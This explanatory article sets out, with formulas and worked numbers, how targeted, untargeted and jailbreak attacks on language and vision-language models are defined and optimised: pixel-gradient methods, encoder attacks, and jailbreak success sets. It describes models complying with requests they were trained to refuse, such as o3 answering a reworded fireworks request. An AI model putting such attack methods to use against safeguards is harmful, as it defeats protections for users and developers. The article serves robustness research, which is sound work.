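# Targeted, untargeted and jailbreak attacks on language and vision-language models: how their objectives differ

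## Background: how these models produce outputs and what an attacker controls

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is an input designed to make the model produce an output it should not. Research on these attacks began with spam filters and image classifiers. Much of it now concerns language models, which take text and produce text, and vision-language models, which also take images.

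An attacker who chooses the input to one of these models may have any of three goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the output is wrong in any way. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2023), a model captioned a photograph "A herd of horses grazing in a field", but after an invisible change to the pixels it described a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket. Any other wrong caption would also have counted as a success. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives an output fixed in advance, such as the caption "Please reset your password" for that same photograph. A jailbreak succeeds if a model carries out a request it was trained to refuse, as when a tutoring model trained not to write pupils' essays writes one.

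*A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong et al., 2025) lists targeted, untargeted and jailbreak attacks as the three main categories of attack on vision-language models. The targeted and untargeted goals come from work on image classifiers, while the jailbreak goal could arise only after developers began training models to refuse.

### How a model assigns probability to a response

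A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt x, the model computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software around the model picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until a token that marks the end comes up. The probability of a whole response y, made of the tokens y_1 to y_T, is therefore a product:

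p(y|x) = ∏ p(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here y_<t is the tokens of the response before position t, and the product runs over all T positions. If the tokens of a three-token response have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 at their respective steps, the whole response has a probability of 0.36. Almost every string of tokens has a nonzero probability under this formula, though for most strings it is tiny. The attacker changes x to shift these probabilities.

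Some applications choose the most probable token at every step, which makes the response repeatable. Others sample tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the same attack prompt may work on one try and fail on the next.

A vision-language model adds an image encoder in front of the language model. *LRCP* (2026) describes the design that most current models share, in which the encoder turns the image into a list of vectors and a smaller network, called a projector, maps them into the space where the language model represents its own tokens. The language model then processes these vectors, called visual tokens, together with the text tokens of the prompt. Such a model still generates only text tokens, according to the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026). OpenFlamingo, the model that Schlarmann and Hein attacked, instead uses extra layers inside the language model that draw on the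 image features. The same formula applies to both designs, with x now standing for the image and the text together, so a change to one pixel can shift the probability of every word in the response.

### Loss and gradient

Training needs a single number for how badly a model does on a given example. For language models that number is usually the negative log-likelihood:

−log p(y|x) = −∑ log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

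The loss gets smaller as the model gives the response y a higher probability. With natural logarithms, the response above, with probability 0.36, has a loss of about 1.02; at a probability of 0.01, the loss would be about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that the model has learned, to reduce the loss over many examples.

The training program decides how to adjust the model's weights by computing a gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For an image, the result is one number per pixel value, showing how fast the loss would rise or fall if that value grew slightly. Schlarmann and Hein ran untargeted attacks by following this gradient upwards on the correct caption, which makes that caption less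 likely, and targeted attacks by following it downwards on a caption chosen by the attacker, which makes the chosen caption more likely.

### Origins in image classification

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the earliest known attacks of this kind to 1988, and the earliest on spam filters built on linear classifiers to 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found that deep image classifiers fail on altered pictures that look unchanged to a person. For a given image and a chosen label, they searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the classifier output that label. In one demonstration, such changes made the classifier label a set of quite different pictures "ostrich".

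Their problem was therefore a targeted one from the start, although several of their measurements counted any misclassification. In one of these, a classifier still recognised 51% of handwritten digits under random noise heavy enough to make them hardly readable, while optimised changes about a sixteenth as large brought its accuracy to zero. The direction of the change evidently matters much more than its size. Digits altered to fool one model also fooled others, at rates ranging from 2% to 87%.

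A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step. Their fast gradient sign method adds to the image x the perturbation

η = ε · sign(∇_x J(θ, x, y))

where J is the loss, θ the weights, y the correct label and ε the largest change that any pixel may undergo. The method raises the loss on the right label and has no preference among the wrong ones, so it is untargeted. On handwritten digits it drove the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9%, with changes of up to a quarter of the pixel range, which still left the digits legible.

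Goodfellow and colleagues also offered a reason why many tiny changes can have a large effect. A linear model adds up its n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have an average size of m, the sum grows by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, moving each value by one brightness level out of 255 shifts the sum by about 5.9, though nobody could see the difference. Deep networks are not linear, but they argued that these networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply. The success of their one-step method supports this explanation, but Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that the field still struggles to explain fully why these weaknesses exist.

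### Pixels and tokens

The arithmetic above depends on small steps, which an attacker can take with images. A pixel value in an ordinary digital image has 256 levels, close enough together that the attacker can treat the value as continuous, follow the gradient and round at the end.

Text is discrete, so no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". An attacker can compute a gradient with respect to the vector that represents a token, but a small step along it normally produces a vector that matches no token. The attacker therefore has to swap whole tokens and test the results, using the gradient as a rough guide to which swaps to try. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out that the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length. For example, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives roughly 10^94 different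 strings of twenty tokens.

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested automated attacks on text problems known to have a successful adversarial input, and the best attacks of the time still failed to find one. A failed search over text is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Later results support this conclusion. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* cites work from 2024 that reached success rates near 100% by combining human-written prompts with automated optimisation. In the 2023 paper, attacks through the image worked easily against vision-language models. Ye and colleagues stress that adding images to a language model gives attackers a continuous input where they previously had only a discrete one.

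### Refusal training and the third goal

A language model fresh from its first round of training has learned to continue text from the internet, and it will continue harmful text as readily as any other. Developers then train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, the first of these later stages, the model learns from example prompts paired with good responses. Refusals enter simply as more examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes the procedure as the negative log-likelihood loss from above, computed over a mixture of ordinary prompts with helpful answers and harmful prompts with refusals. Citing earlier work, it puts the share of refusals needed at only about 5% of the examples, often enough for safe responses to about 95% of harmful prompts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) makes the balance explicit:

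α · (loss on refusals of harmful requests) + (1 − α) · (loss on helpful answers to benign requests)

A larger α, between 0 and 1, puts more weight on safety and may cost usefulness.

Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model generates responses, and a scoring system rewards the better ones. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) describes fine-tuning the model on examples of reasoning about the company's refusal policy, then using reinforcement learning on benign and harmful queries to help it distinguish between them more precisely.

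Safety training makes a refusal very likely and a compliant answer very unlikely for prompts like those in the training data, but it does not necessarily remove the knowledge that a compliant answer would draw on. The boundary between the prompts a model refuses and those it answers also does not always fall where the developer wants it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's model o3. Given two prompts for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance, the model fully answered the one in neutral engineering language and refused the one with blunter wording.

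OpenAI responded by rewarding the output for what it contains. The reward is the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a plainly unsafe answer gets nothing however helpful it is, while a partial answer at a safe level of detail can still get a substantial reward. OpenAI used this method to train GPT-5. A model trained this way can give a partial answer instead of refusing or fully complying, which makes it harder to decide whether a jailbreak has succeeded.

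Users developed the first jailbreaks. Carlini and colleagues recall that some early ones against ChatGPT presented the request as part of research into harmful outputs. They connected this practice to a decade of work on adversarial examples by asking whether optimised inputs could also defeat refusal training. NIST defines a jailbreak as an attempt by the model's user to circumvent restrictions on its outputs. It classifies jailbreaks under "misuse enablement", a separate objective from making a system perform its task badly. This separation is sensible because a jailbroken model may answer the question correctly, whereas the giraffe caption is a failure by any standard.

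### Access and control

A chatbot user controls only part of the model's input. The application wraps each message in markers that show who is speaking, and it often puts the developer's instructions in front. Carlini and colleagues write the full input as P_pre, X and P_post joined end to end, where the attacker chooses only X. The attacker may also be someone other than the user. In the setting that Schlarmann and Hein studied, a third party alters an image that an honest user later passes to the model, so the change has to escape the user's notice. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot in a private session doesn't need to hide the attack from another user.

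Attackers also differ in what they know. With white-box access, an attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients directly, as anyone can for a model whose weights are public. With black-box access, which is what people using a commercial model over the internet usually have, an attacker can only submit inputs and look at outputs. If the service returns probabilities along with the text, the attacker can estimate a gradient by trying small variations of the input. The attacker can also build the input on an open model and hope that it transfers, as many of Szegedy and colleagues' images did. Intermediate cases, such as knowing which image encoder a model contains but not its other weights, are called gray-box access.

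In all three kinds of attack, the attacker controls only the input, and the model's weights stay fixed. This excludes poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the training data, and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone with control of the weights trains the model to stop refusing. Rando and colleagues note that an attacker who can alter the model as well as the input is strictly more powerful. They add that attacking an image classifier would then be trivial, because the attacker could retrain it to be inaccurate.

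## One general attack problem and the three goals written in it

An attacker who controls only the input has one decision to make: which input to submit. All three goals therefore fit a single optimisation problem:

maximise P(Y ∈ S | x̃) over all x̃ ∈ A(x)

Here x is the original input, such as a photograph that a user wants captioned, and x̃ is the input that the attacker submits in its place. The admissible set A(x) contains every input the attacker may submit. Y is the model's response, and the success set S contains every response that the attacker counts as a success. The probability that Y is in S is the sum of p(y|x̃), the product from the previous section, over all responses y in S. If the application always takes the most probable token, each input has only one possible response, so the probability is either 0 or 1. If it samples, the probability can also be anywhere in between.

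Some definitions leave this randomness out. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) treats jailbreaking as a feasibility problem, in which the attacker must find a prompt whose response passes a yes-or-no test. That is enough for a model that always gives the same response to the same prompt. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Jailbreak on Multimodal LLMs*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2025) had the vision-language model MiniGPT-4 respond 40 times to each input in a collection of harmful requests. Some inputs never produced a harmful response, some always did, and others did some of the time. They therefore define an input's jailbreak probability as the share of harmful responses over an unlimited number of tries, written P(Y ∈ S | x̃), where S is the set of harmful responses. An estimate from n tries has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true probability. For an input that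 works half the time, the standard deviation is about 22 percentage points with five tries and 8 with forty.

Researchers usually can't find the true maximum, so they can only bound it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* describes the search for the worst case as NP-hard in most practical settings, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general. An input that succeeds 30% of the time proves that the maximum is at least 30%. An upper bound requires a certificate, a mathematical proof that covers every input in A(x), and a failed attack doesn't provide one, however long it ran.

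### The inputs an attacker may submit

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) sorts attackers by how freely they can choose the input. The most restricted attacker receives an example and may change it only in ways nobody would notice. Others may make any change that preserves the content, or submit anything a person would take for a real input. The least restricted may submit any input. For images, researchers usually express the strictest limit as a perturbation budget, so that A(x) contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε.

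Besides hiding the attack, the budget is meant to keep the correct answer the same. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that it rests on the assumption that small changes do not alter the input's true class. Let C(x) be the set of acceptable answers to x. If every x̃ in A(x) still shows what x showed, then C(x̃) is the same as C(x), and a response outside C(x) is also wrong for x̃. Without any limit, the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. The model would then correctly answer "dog", even though that answer is outside C(x). Rando and colleagues dismiss this attack as uninteresting.

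The limit does not have to be on the size of the change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out that in malware detection, the attacker may rewrite as much of a program as they like, provided it keeps its malicious behaviour.

Researchers have also used the trivial attack to check evaluations of image-classifier defences. If a defence still holds when the attacker can change the image without limit, something is probably wrong with the evaluation, because replacing the whole image should work. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* reports that this check does not carry over to chat models, because in early 2025 even attackers with no limit on the prompt needed considerable manual effort to break them.

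Jailbreaks have less need for a limit on the admissible set, because rewording the prompt does not make a forbidden answer acceptable. Rando and colleagues point out that whether "dog" is an error depends on the picture, while harmful output should never occur, whatever the input. But without any limit, an attacker can type out the harmful text and ask the model to repeat it. The response then belongs to the success set, although the attacker has gained nothing. A sensible A(x) for jailbreaks would therefore exclude prompts that already contain the answer. Applying this rule still takes judgement, since a prompt can contain half of an answer, and Rando and colleagues see no universal standard for which prompts count as valid attacks.

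### The outputs that count as success

The three goals correspond to three choices of S:

- For an untargeted attack, S is everything outside C(x), the acceptable answers to the original input.
- For a targeted attack, S contains one output t, which the attacker chose in advance.
- For a jailbreak, S is H(q), the set of responses that carry out a forbidden request q.

Untargeted and targeted goals have a long history in work on classifiers. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues write them as f(x′) ≠ y and f(x′) = t, where f(x′) is the label the classifier gives the altered input, y is the correct label and t is the target label. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) separates two kinds of targeted attack. In one, the attacker must alter a specific input so that the classifier gives it the target label. In the other, the attacker may build an input from scratch, which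 can be a "fooling image" that shows nothing recognisable but still gets the target label. Both attacks have the same success set, {t}, and differ only in the admissible set.

C(x) normally contains one label for a classifier but many sentences for a captioning model, since "Horses grazing in a field" is as acceptable as "A herd of horses grazing in a field". An attack that only changes the wording has not succeeded, so the condition f(x′) ≠ y is too weak for models that write text.

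It also matters whether the model's new answer is compared with the right answer or with its earlier one. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* defines the worst case as the largest possible distance between the model's output on x and its output on x̃. Under that definition, a change that makes the model correct an earlier mistake would count as a successful attack. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues note that many papers require the model to classify the original correctly, while some accept any change of label. If S is defined through C(x), a corrected mistake falls outside it.

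For jailbreaks, the set depends on q, the request the attacker wants fulfilled, which may look nothing like the prompt. *SoK* (2026), a systematic review of jailbreak attacks, describes the attacker as transforming a harmful prompt into a jailbreak prompt, and it has the judge compare the response with the harmful prompt. Suppose a pupil wants an essay from the tutoring model, which refuses to write them, and rewords the request so heavily that the model supplies a list of essay topics. The response fully answers the reworded prompt, but the attempt failed because the pupil still has no essay.

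*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* uses a yes-or-no test that takes only the response as input and leaves the request implicit. Without the request, the test defines one large set of outputs that the model should never produce for anyone. That set suits a developer, who wants to prevent every harmful output, including one that nobody asked for. An attacker who wants q gets no benefit from a harmful response about something else, so H(q) represents this attacker's goal.

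Nobody can write out H(q) in full. Rando and colleagues stress that "harmful" has no formal definition, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* points to a grey area of responses that sound compliant but are incorrect. Whether these belong in H(q) depends on whether a response must carry out the request correctly or only attempt it. *SelfDefend* (2024) writes the jailbreak goal as maximising the probability that a judge finds the response harmful according to a fixed goal, and it lists the judge's accuracy among its assumptions. Without that assumption, the attacker would be maximising the probability of whatever the judge labels harmful, even if it falls outside H(q).

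### Five outputs and three inputs

A small invented example shows how much the goals can differ. In it, a user has made a forbidden request, so a refusal is the correct response. The model has only five possible outputs: the refusal, nonsense, a sentence that a targeted attacker has chosen, and two different answers that carry out the request. The attacker may submit any of three inputs, a, b and c. The last three rows of the table give the total probability of each success set.

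| | Input a | Input b | Input c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Nonsense | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chosen sentence | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Forbidden answer 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Forbidden answer 2 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| **Untargeted success** | **0.95** | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| **Targeted success** | 0.02 | **0.60** | 0.05 |
| **Jailbreak success** | 0.08 | 0.05 | **0.50** |

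An untargeted attacker would submit input a, a targeted attacker would submit input b, and a jailbreaker would submit input c. The best input for each goal does badly on at least one of the others. Input a almost eliminates the refusal, but it produces a forbidden answer only 8% of the time. Input c is the least effective of the three at preventing a refusal but by far the best at obtaining a forbidden answer.

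With input c, the refusal is also the most probable single response, at 0.40 against 0.25 for each forbidden answer. The jailbreaker does well because either forbidden answer is acceptable, and their probabilities add up to 0.50. If the application always takes the most probable token instead of sampling, the result depends on how the responses begin. If the two forbidden answers share a first token and every other response starts with its own, the shared token has a probability of 0.50, against 0.40 for the refusal's first token, so the model always gives one of the forbidden answers. If all five responses begin differently, the model always refuses.

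### When one kind of success implies another

Suppose that a targeted and an untargeted attacker have the same admissible set, and that t lies outside C(x). Every response that satisfies the targeted attacker then satisfies the untargeted one too, so for any input

P(Y = t | x̃) ≤ P(Y ∉ C(x) | x̃)

The best achievable untargeted success rate is therefore at least as high as the best achievable targeted rate. In the example, they are 95% and 60%. An input with a high untargeted rate can still have a low targeted rate. Input a produces a wrong output 95% of the time but the chosen sentence only 2% of the time.

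Both conditions are necessary. If t is an acceptable answer, a targeted attack can succeed without causing any error. If the targeted attacker is allowed to change pixels by more than the untargeted one, the targeted success rate may be higher, and the comparison doesn't show which goal is harder.

The gap between the targeted and untargeted goals depends on how many wrong outputs there are. A malware detector has only two labels, so the only wrong label for a malicious program is "benign", and the two goals coincide. With a thousand labels, they differ. With free text, the untargeted attacker can choose from vastly many wrong responses, while the targeted attacker still has one. However, the number of responses in a set does not determine their total probability. Input b, for example, gives a single sentence a probability of 0.60.

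Whether a successful jailbreak is also a successful untargeted attack depends on the standard that defines C. If the standard is the developer's policy, the acceptable responses to a forbidden request are refusals and perhaps safe partial answers, so H(q) lies entirely outside C(q) and the same inequality applies as for t. If the standard is accuracy, the correct answer to a forbidden question is acceptable, and a jailbreak that obtains it has not caused an error.

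A jailbreak differs in kind from targeted and untargeted attacks, which aim to make the model fail at its task. A jailbreaker usually wants the model to perform well on a task it was trained to decline. The pupil who jailbreaks the tutoring model, for example, wants a good essay. An attack that reduced the model's output to nonsense would be a near-perfect untargeted attack by the policy standard, but it would be useless to the pupil.

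### Success as an expected reward

A yes-or-no set cannot express that one response is more harmful than another. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, give a more general definition in which every response has a score. The attacker looks for the admissible input with the highest average score:

maximise E[Reward(Y, x̃)] over all x̃ ∈ A(x)

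The average is over the model's responses to x̃, weighted by their probabilities. If the reward is 1 for every response in S and 0 for all others, the average is P(Y ∈ S | x̃), so the problem at the start of this section is a special case. Rewarding only responses outside C(x) gives the untargeted goal, and rewarding only t gives the targeted one. Geisler and colleagues mention factuality as another property that a different reward would cover.

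For jailbreaks, a judge scores each response between 0 and 1. A judge is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the responses it scores at 0.8 are harmful. With such a judge, the average score equals the probability that the model's response to x̃ is harmful. Suppose the judge gives the first forbidden answer in the example 0.9, the second 0.4 and everything else 0. The expected reward for input c is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.325, which means a 32.5% chance of a harmful response if the judge is well calibrated.

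That reading fails if the score measures how complete an answer is. An input that always produces half of an answer would have an expected reward of 0.5, while one that produces the complete answer 45% of the time and a refusal otherwise would have only 0.45. Someone who needs the complete answer should prefer the second input, despite its lower average. The success-set form avoids this problem by fixing in advance which responses are good enough. In practice the two forms may often agree, since Geisler and colleagues found that the judges they used almost always gave scores close to 0 or 1.

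The reward may depend on the original input, the altered one, or both. For a jailbreak, it should depend on the original request because, as *SoK* explains, the altered prompt may no longer express what the attacker wants.

### Correcting three published formulas

The survey by Ye and colleagues gives a formula for each of the three goals. Its descriptions in words broadly agree with the definitions above, but the formulas, read literally, describe different problems. In each formula, f(x) is the model's output, and L is a loss that gets smaller as the output gets closer to a given answer.

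They write the targeted goal as

minimise L(f(x_mod), y_target) over x_mod

where x_mod is the modified input. Nothing ties x_mod to an original input. An attacker who wants the caption "a giraffe drinking from a bucket" could solve this problem by submitting a photograph of a giraffe drinking from a bucket. The survey's text requires the target to be incorrect, but the formula doesn't include that condition either. Both belong in it:

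minimise L(f(x̃), t) over x̃ ∈ A(x), with t ∉ C(x)

If L is the negative log-likelihood of t, the solution is the input that maximises P(Y = t | x̃), because taking the logarithm does not change which input is best.

The formula for the untargeted goal has a more serious fault:

minimise L(f(x_mod), y) over x_mod, subject to f(x_mod) ≠ y

Here y is the correct output, and a low loss on y means the model still gives it a high probability. The formula therefore selects an input on which the model is wrong but as close as possible to being right. In the five-output example, let f(x̃) be the most probable response and y the refusal. Input c is excluded because its most probable response is the refusal. Input a has a loss of −log 0.05 ≈ 3.0, and input b has a loss of −log 0.30 ≈ 1.2. The formula selects b, even though the model refuses 30% of the time on b and only 5% of the time on a.

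There are two ways to repair it, and Carlini and colleagues gave both in 2019 as standard measures of robustness. One is to maximise the loss within a budget:

maximise L(f(x̃), y) over x̃ ∈ A(x)

The other keeps the minimum and the constraint but minimises the size of the change, D(x, x̃), in place of the loss:

minimise D(x, x̃), subject to f(x̃) ∉ C(x)

The second version has the same form as the survey's formula. Its purpose is to find the smallest change that causes any error, so a barely wrong output is enough. The first version measures how badly a model can fail within a given budget, while the second measures how small a budget is enough to make it fail. When many answers are acceptable, the first version has a weakness that the second avoids: it can reach a high loss by making the reference caption unlikely while an equally good paraphrase becomes likely. Maximising P(Y ∉ C(x) |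 x̃) directly would prevent this, if we could list every answer in C(x).

For jailbreaks, Ye and colleagues write

minimise R(f(x)) over x, subject to y_restricted ∈ O

where R measures how effective the model's safety mechanisms are and O is the set of restricted outputs. The constraint says only that a restricted output belongs to the set of restricted outputs. It does not mention x, so it rules out no input. That leaves R to do all the work, and the result depends entirely on how one measures it. If R is the probability of a refusal, the best choice in the example is input a, which produces nonsense 85% of the time. The formula also contains no request, so it cannot distinguish the answer that the attacker wanted from any other restricted output. A version that corrects both faults is

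maximise P(Y ∈ H(q) | x̃) over x̃ ∈ A(q)

where A(q) holds the prompts that the attacker may use in pursuit of q.

How tightly to limit A(q) depends on the situation. Geisler and colleagues consider it generally sensible to allow every possible input. For attacks that append tokens to a request, they take the admissible set to be the request followed by any allowed suffix. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, require jailbreak prompts to stay sufficiently similar to a set of benign prompts in meaning, fluency or appearance. The pixel budget keeps the altered image close to the original so that the correct answer stays the same, whereas similarity to benign prompts helps an attack go unnoticed, which is useful when a filter screens incoming prompts.

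## Untargeted attacks: pushing the output away from the right answer

An untargeted attacker wants any response outside C(x), the set of acceptable answers, but nobody can list C(x) for a model that writes free text. Researchers therefore usually pick one answer y that they know to be right and make it as unlikely as possible:

maximise −log p(y | x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here δ is the change to the image, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value. Schlarmann and Hein state the problem this way for vision-language models, as do Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. The loss on y is a surrogate loss, which usually but not always rises as the model gets closer to an error.

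### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method takes one full-size step along the gradient at the original image, but that gradient is reliable only for small changes. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the loss for the first three levels and lowers it after that. With a budget of eight levels, a single step overshoots the peak by five and may leave the loss lower than at the start.

Projected gradient ascent takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

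x_(k+1) = Π[x_k + α · sign(∇_x −log p(y | x_k))]

Here x_k is the image after k steps and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any pixel that has left the budget back to the nearest allowed value. For example, a pixel that started at 120 with a budget of eight levels may not exceed 128, so the projection turns 131 into 128. Most papers call the method PGD, for projected gradient descent, even when it increases the loss. Schlarmann and Hein used a variant, APGD, that adjusts the step size automatically.

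Running the attack for more steps makes it much stronger. With a budget of one brightness level out of 255, Schlarmann and Hein's untargeted attack brought OpenFlamingo's CIDEr score on 100 images to 73.9 after one step, 19.4 after a hundred and 7.5 after five thousand. For comparison, correct captions shuffled among the images scored about 3. The untargeted score was still falling at the end, so a model's measured robustness depends partly on how much computing time the evaluator uses. Targeted attacks needed many more steps before they began to succeed.

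### The margin loss

A model's loss on the right answer can be higher when it is correct than when it is wrong, so gradient ascent on the loss can favour a correct output. For example, if a classifier with three labels gives the right label a probability of 0.40 and each wrong label 0.30, the loss is 0.92, but the classifier is still correct. If it gives the right label 0.45 and one wrong label 0.55, the loss is only 0.80, but the classifier is wrong.

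In 2017, Carlini and Wagner popularised an alternative that measures the gap between the right label and its closest rival. Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

g(x̃) = max(f_y(x̃) − max f_i(x̃), −κ)

where f_i is the score the model gives label i before it converts scores to probabilities, and the inner maximum runs over all labels except y. The attacker makes g as small as possible. It is negative exactly when a wrong label outscores the right one. If the right label has a score of 5 and its closest rival 3, then g is 2. The constant κ sets how large a lead the wrong label needs. Once it has that lead, g stops falling, and the attacker can concentrate on making the change to the image smaller. The full attack therefore minimises ‖δ‖ + c · g, where c sets the balance between the two aims. (Cui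 and colleagues write "maximize" in their problem statement, but they describe the experiments with the correct sign.)

The margin loss also helps against very confident models. The gradient of −log p(y) with respect to the right label's score has size 1 − p(y), so at a probability of 0.999999 it is one millionth. Such a gradient may be rounded to zero at low numerical precision, and the attack then stalls even though the model may be easy to fool. The gradient of the gap between two scores does not shrink as the model grows more confident. The choice of loss does not always matter, however. Malik and colleagues got similar results with the Carlini–Wagner attack and APGD on their most robust model.

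### One right answer among many

When the output is free text, a high loss on the reference caption may only mean that the model has switched to a paraphrase. In the invented example below, the model gives a correct caption 95% of the time before the attack, either the attacker's reference caption or an equally good one.

| | Original image | Altered image A | Altered image B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference caption | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
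| Other correct captions | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Wrong captions | 0.05 | 0.099 | 0.90 |
| **Loss on the reference** | 1.2 | **6.9** | 3.0 |

Maximising the loss on the reference caption selects image A over image B because A's loss is more than twice as high, even though the model captions A correctly 90% of the time and B only 10% of the time.

This problem is probably less severe for long captions than for short answers. The loss on a caption is the sum of the losses on its words, so gradient ascent makes "horses" and "field" unlikely along with "herd", and the new caption usually means something different. If the whole answer is "sofa", the model can answer "couch" instead. Schlarmann and Hein had a related difficulty with VizWiz, a set of questions about images with ten human answers each. Often one of the ten was "unanswerable" while others answered the question. An attack on an informative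 answer could therefore push the model to "unanswerable", which is also on the list, and an attack on "unanswerable" could push it to an informative answer.

One remedy is to attack several references, as Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) do in *Robust CLIP*. Their attack runs APGD against each of an image's five human captions in turn and sets the image aside once its caption score has collapsed. It then attacks the remaining images again at higher numerical precision, starting from the most damaging change found so far. For questions about images, the attack uses the five most common human answers and adds targeted attacks towards fixed irrelevant words. These targeted attacks are valid in an untargeted evaluation because an irrelevant word is also a wrong answer.

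Malik and colleagues compared two untargeted attacks on LLaVA, an open vision-language model, using its standard image encoder, CLIP, and a budget of 8/255. One attack used a single reference, and the stronger, multi-stage attack used several. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, accuracy fell from 75.46% to 26.34% with the single-reference attack and to 0 with the multi-stage attack. On COCO, a set of captioned photographs, the CIDEr score fell from 121.30 to 6.34 with the single-reference attack and to 1.63 with the multi-stage attack.

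The additional references may not explain the whole difference. The one-reference attack ran only at half precision, with 16 bits per number, whereas the multi-stage attack also re-attacked the surviving samples at single precision, with 32 bits. Two other results suggest that the one-reference attack was failing for reasons other than its budget or precision:

- Doubling the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered VQAv2 accuracy under the one-reference attack only from 28.40% to 26.34%, so a lack of room to change the image was not the main obstacle.
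- Schlarmann and colleagues compared their multi-stage attack with a one-reference attack that already ran at single precision. On OpenFlamingo with a hardened encoder and a budget of 4/255, the one-reference attack left a CIDEr score of 55.6 and the multi-stage attack left 21.7.

Precision therefore can't explain the gap in the OpenFlamingo comparison. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of more references from the benefit of more attempts.

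A weak attack can also rank models in the wrong order and make robust training look useless. Malik and colleagues tested LLaVA with an encoder that its developers had trained to resist attacks on image classification. On VQAv2, this version scored 25.66% under the weaker one-reference attack, slightly below LLaVA with the standard encoder. Under the multi-stage attack, it scored 13.18%, while the standard version scored 0.

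### Pushing image features away from their original values

An attacker can avoid choosing a reference answer by attacking the image encoder alone. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, maximise

D(v(x̃), v(x))

where v(x) is the list of numbers that the encoder produces for the image x, and D is the mean squared difference between two such lists. No caption appears in this objective. The attack starts from a copy of the image with a trace of random noise, because at the original image the distance is zero, its lowest possible value, and so is its gradient.

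Attacking only the encoder takes little compute because the encoder made up only 1.6% to 18% of the parameters in the four models tested. On one of them, Qwen2.5-VL, the encoder attack took about 100 seconds per image, while an attack through the whole model ran for over 20 minutes without success.

Zini and colleagues count an untargeted attack as successful when the model's description "no longer reflects the main semantic content of the original image". This is closer to the attacker's real goal than a low probability for one caption, because a paraphrase does not count as success. They had each model describe the image before and after the attack, and a small language model judged whether the two descriptions differed in meaning. With a perturbation budget of 0.05 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale (about 13 levels out of 255), the attack succeeded between 93.0% and 99.8% of the time.

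However, the judge compares the new description with the model's earlier one rather than with the image, so a corrected mistake would count as a successful attack. Two accurate descriptions can also differ if one mentions the dog and the other the garden it is sitting in. Running the judge on pairs of descriptions of unaltered images would show how often this happens. With success rates this high, such cases are unlikely to change the overall result.

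A large change in the features can still leave some answers correct. Cui and colleagues also attacked only the encoder, but they pushed its output away from a text label or caption instead of from its original values. After the attack, only 1.9% of the descriptions by InstructBLIP, another vision-language model, matched one of the image's own captions more closely than any other image's, down from 37.8%. On ScienceQA, a set of science questions with images, the three models they tested lost less than 7% of their accuracy, although the encoders' own accuracy had fallen below 1%. Cui and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because the question often concerns something other than the attacked object and its text may supply enough context. In one example, an attack on the sheep in a photograph ruined LLaVA's answers about the sheep but not its answers about the rest of the scene. An attacker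 who does not know what users will ask about an altered image can therefore expect only some of the answers to be wrong.

### Training against the worst allowed input

Developers can use the same optimisation problem to make a model more robust. Madry, Makelov and colleagues gave this approach its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017):

minimise over θ the average of [max −log p_θ(y | x + δ) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε]

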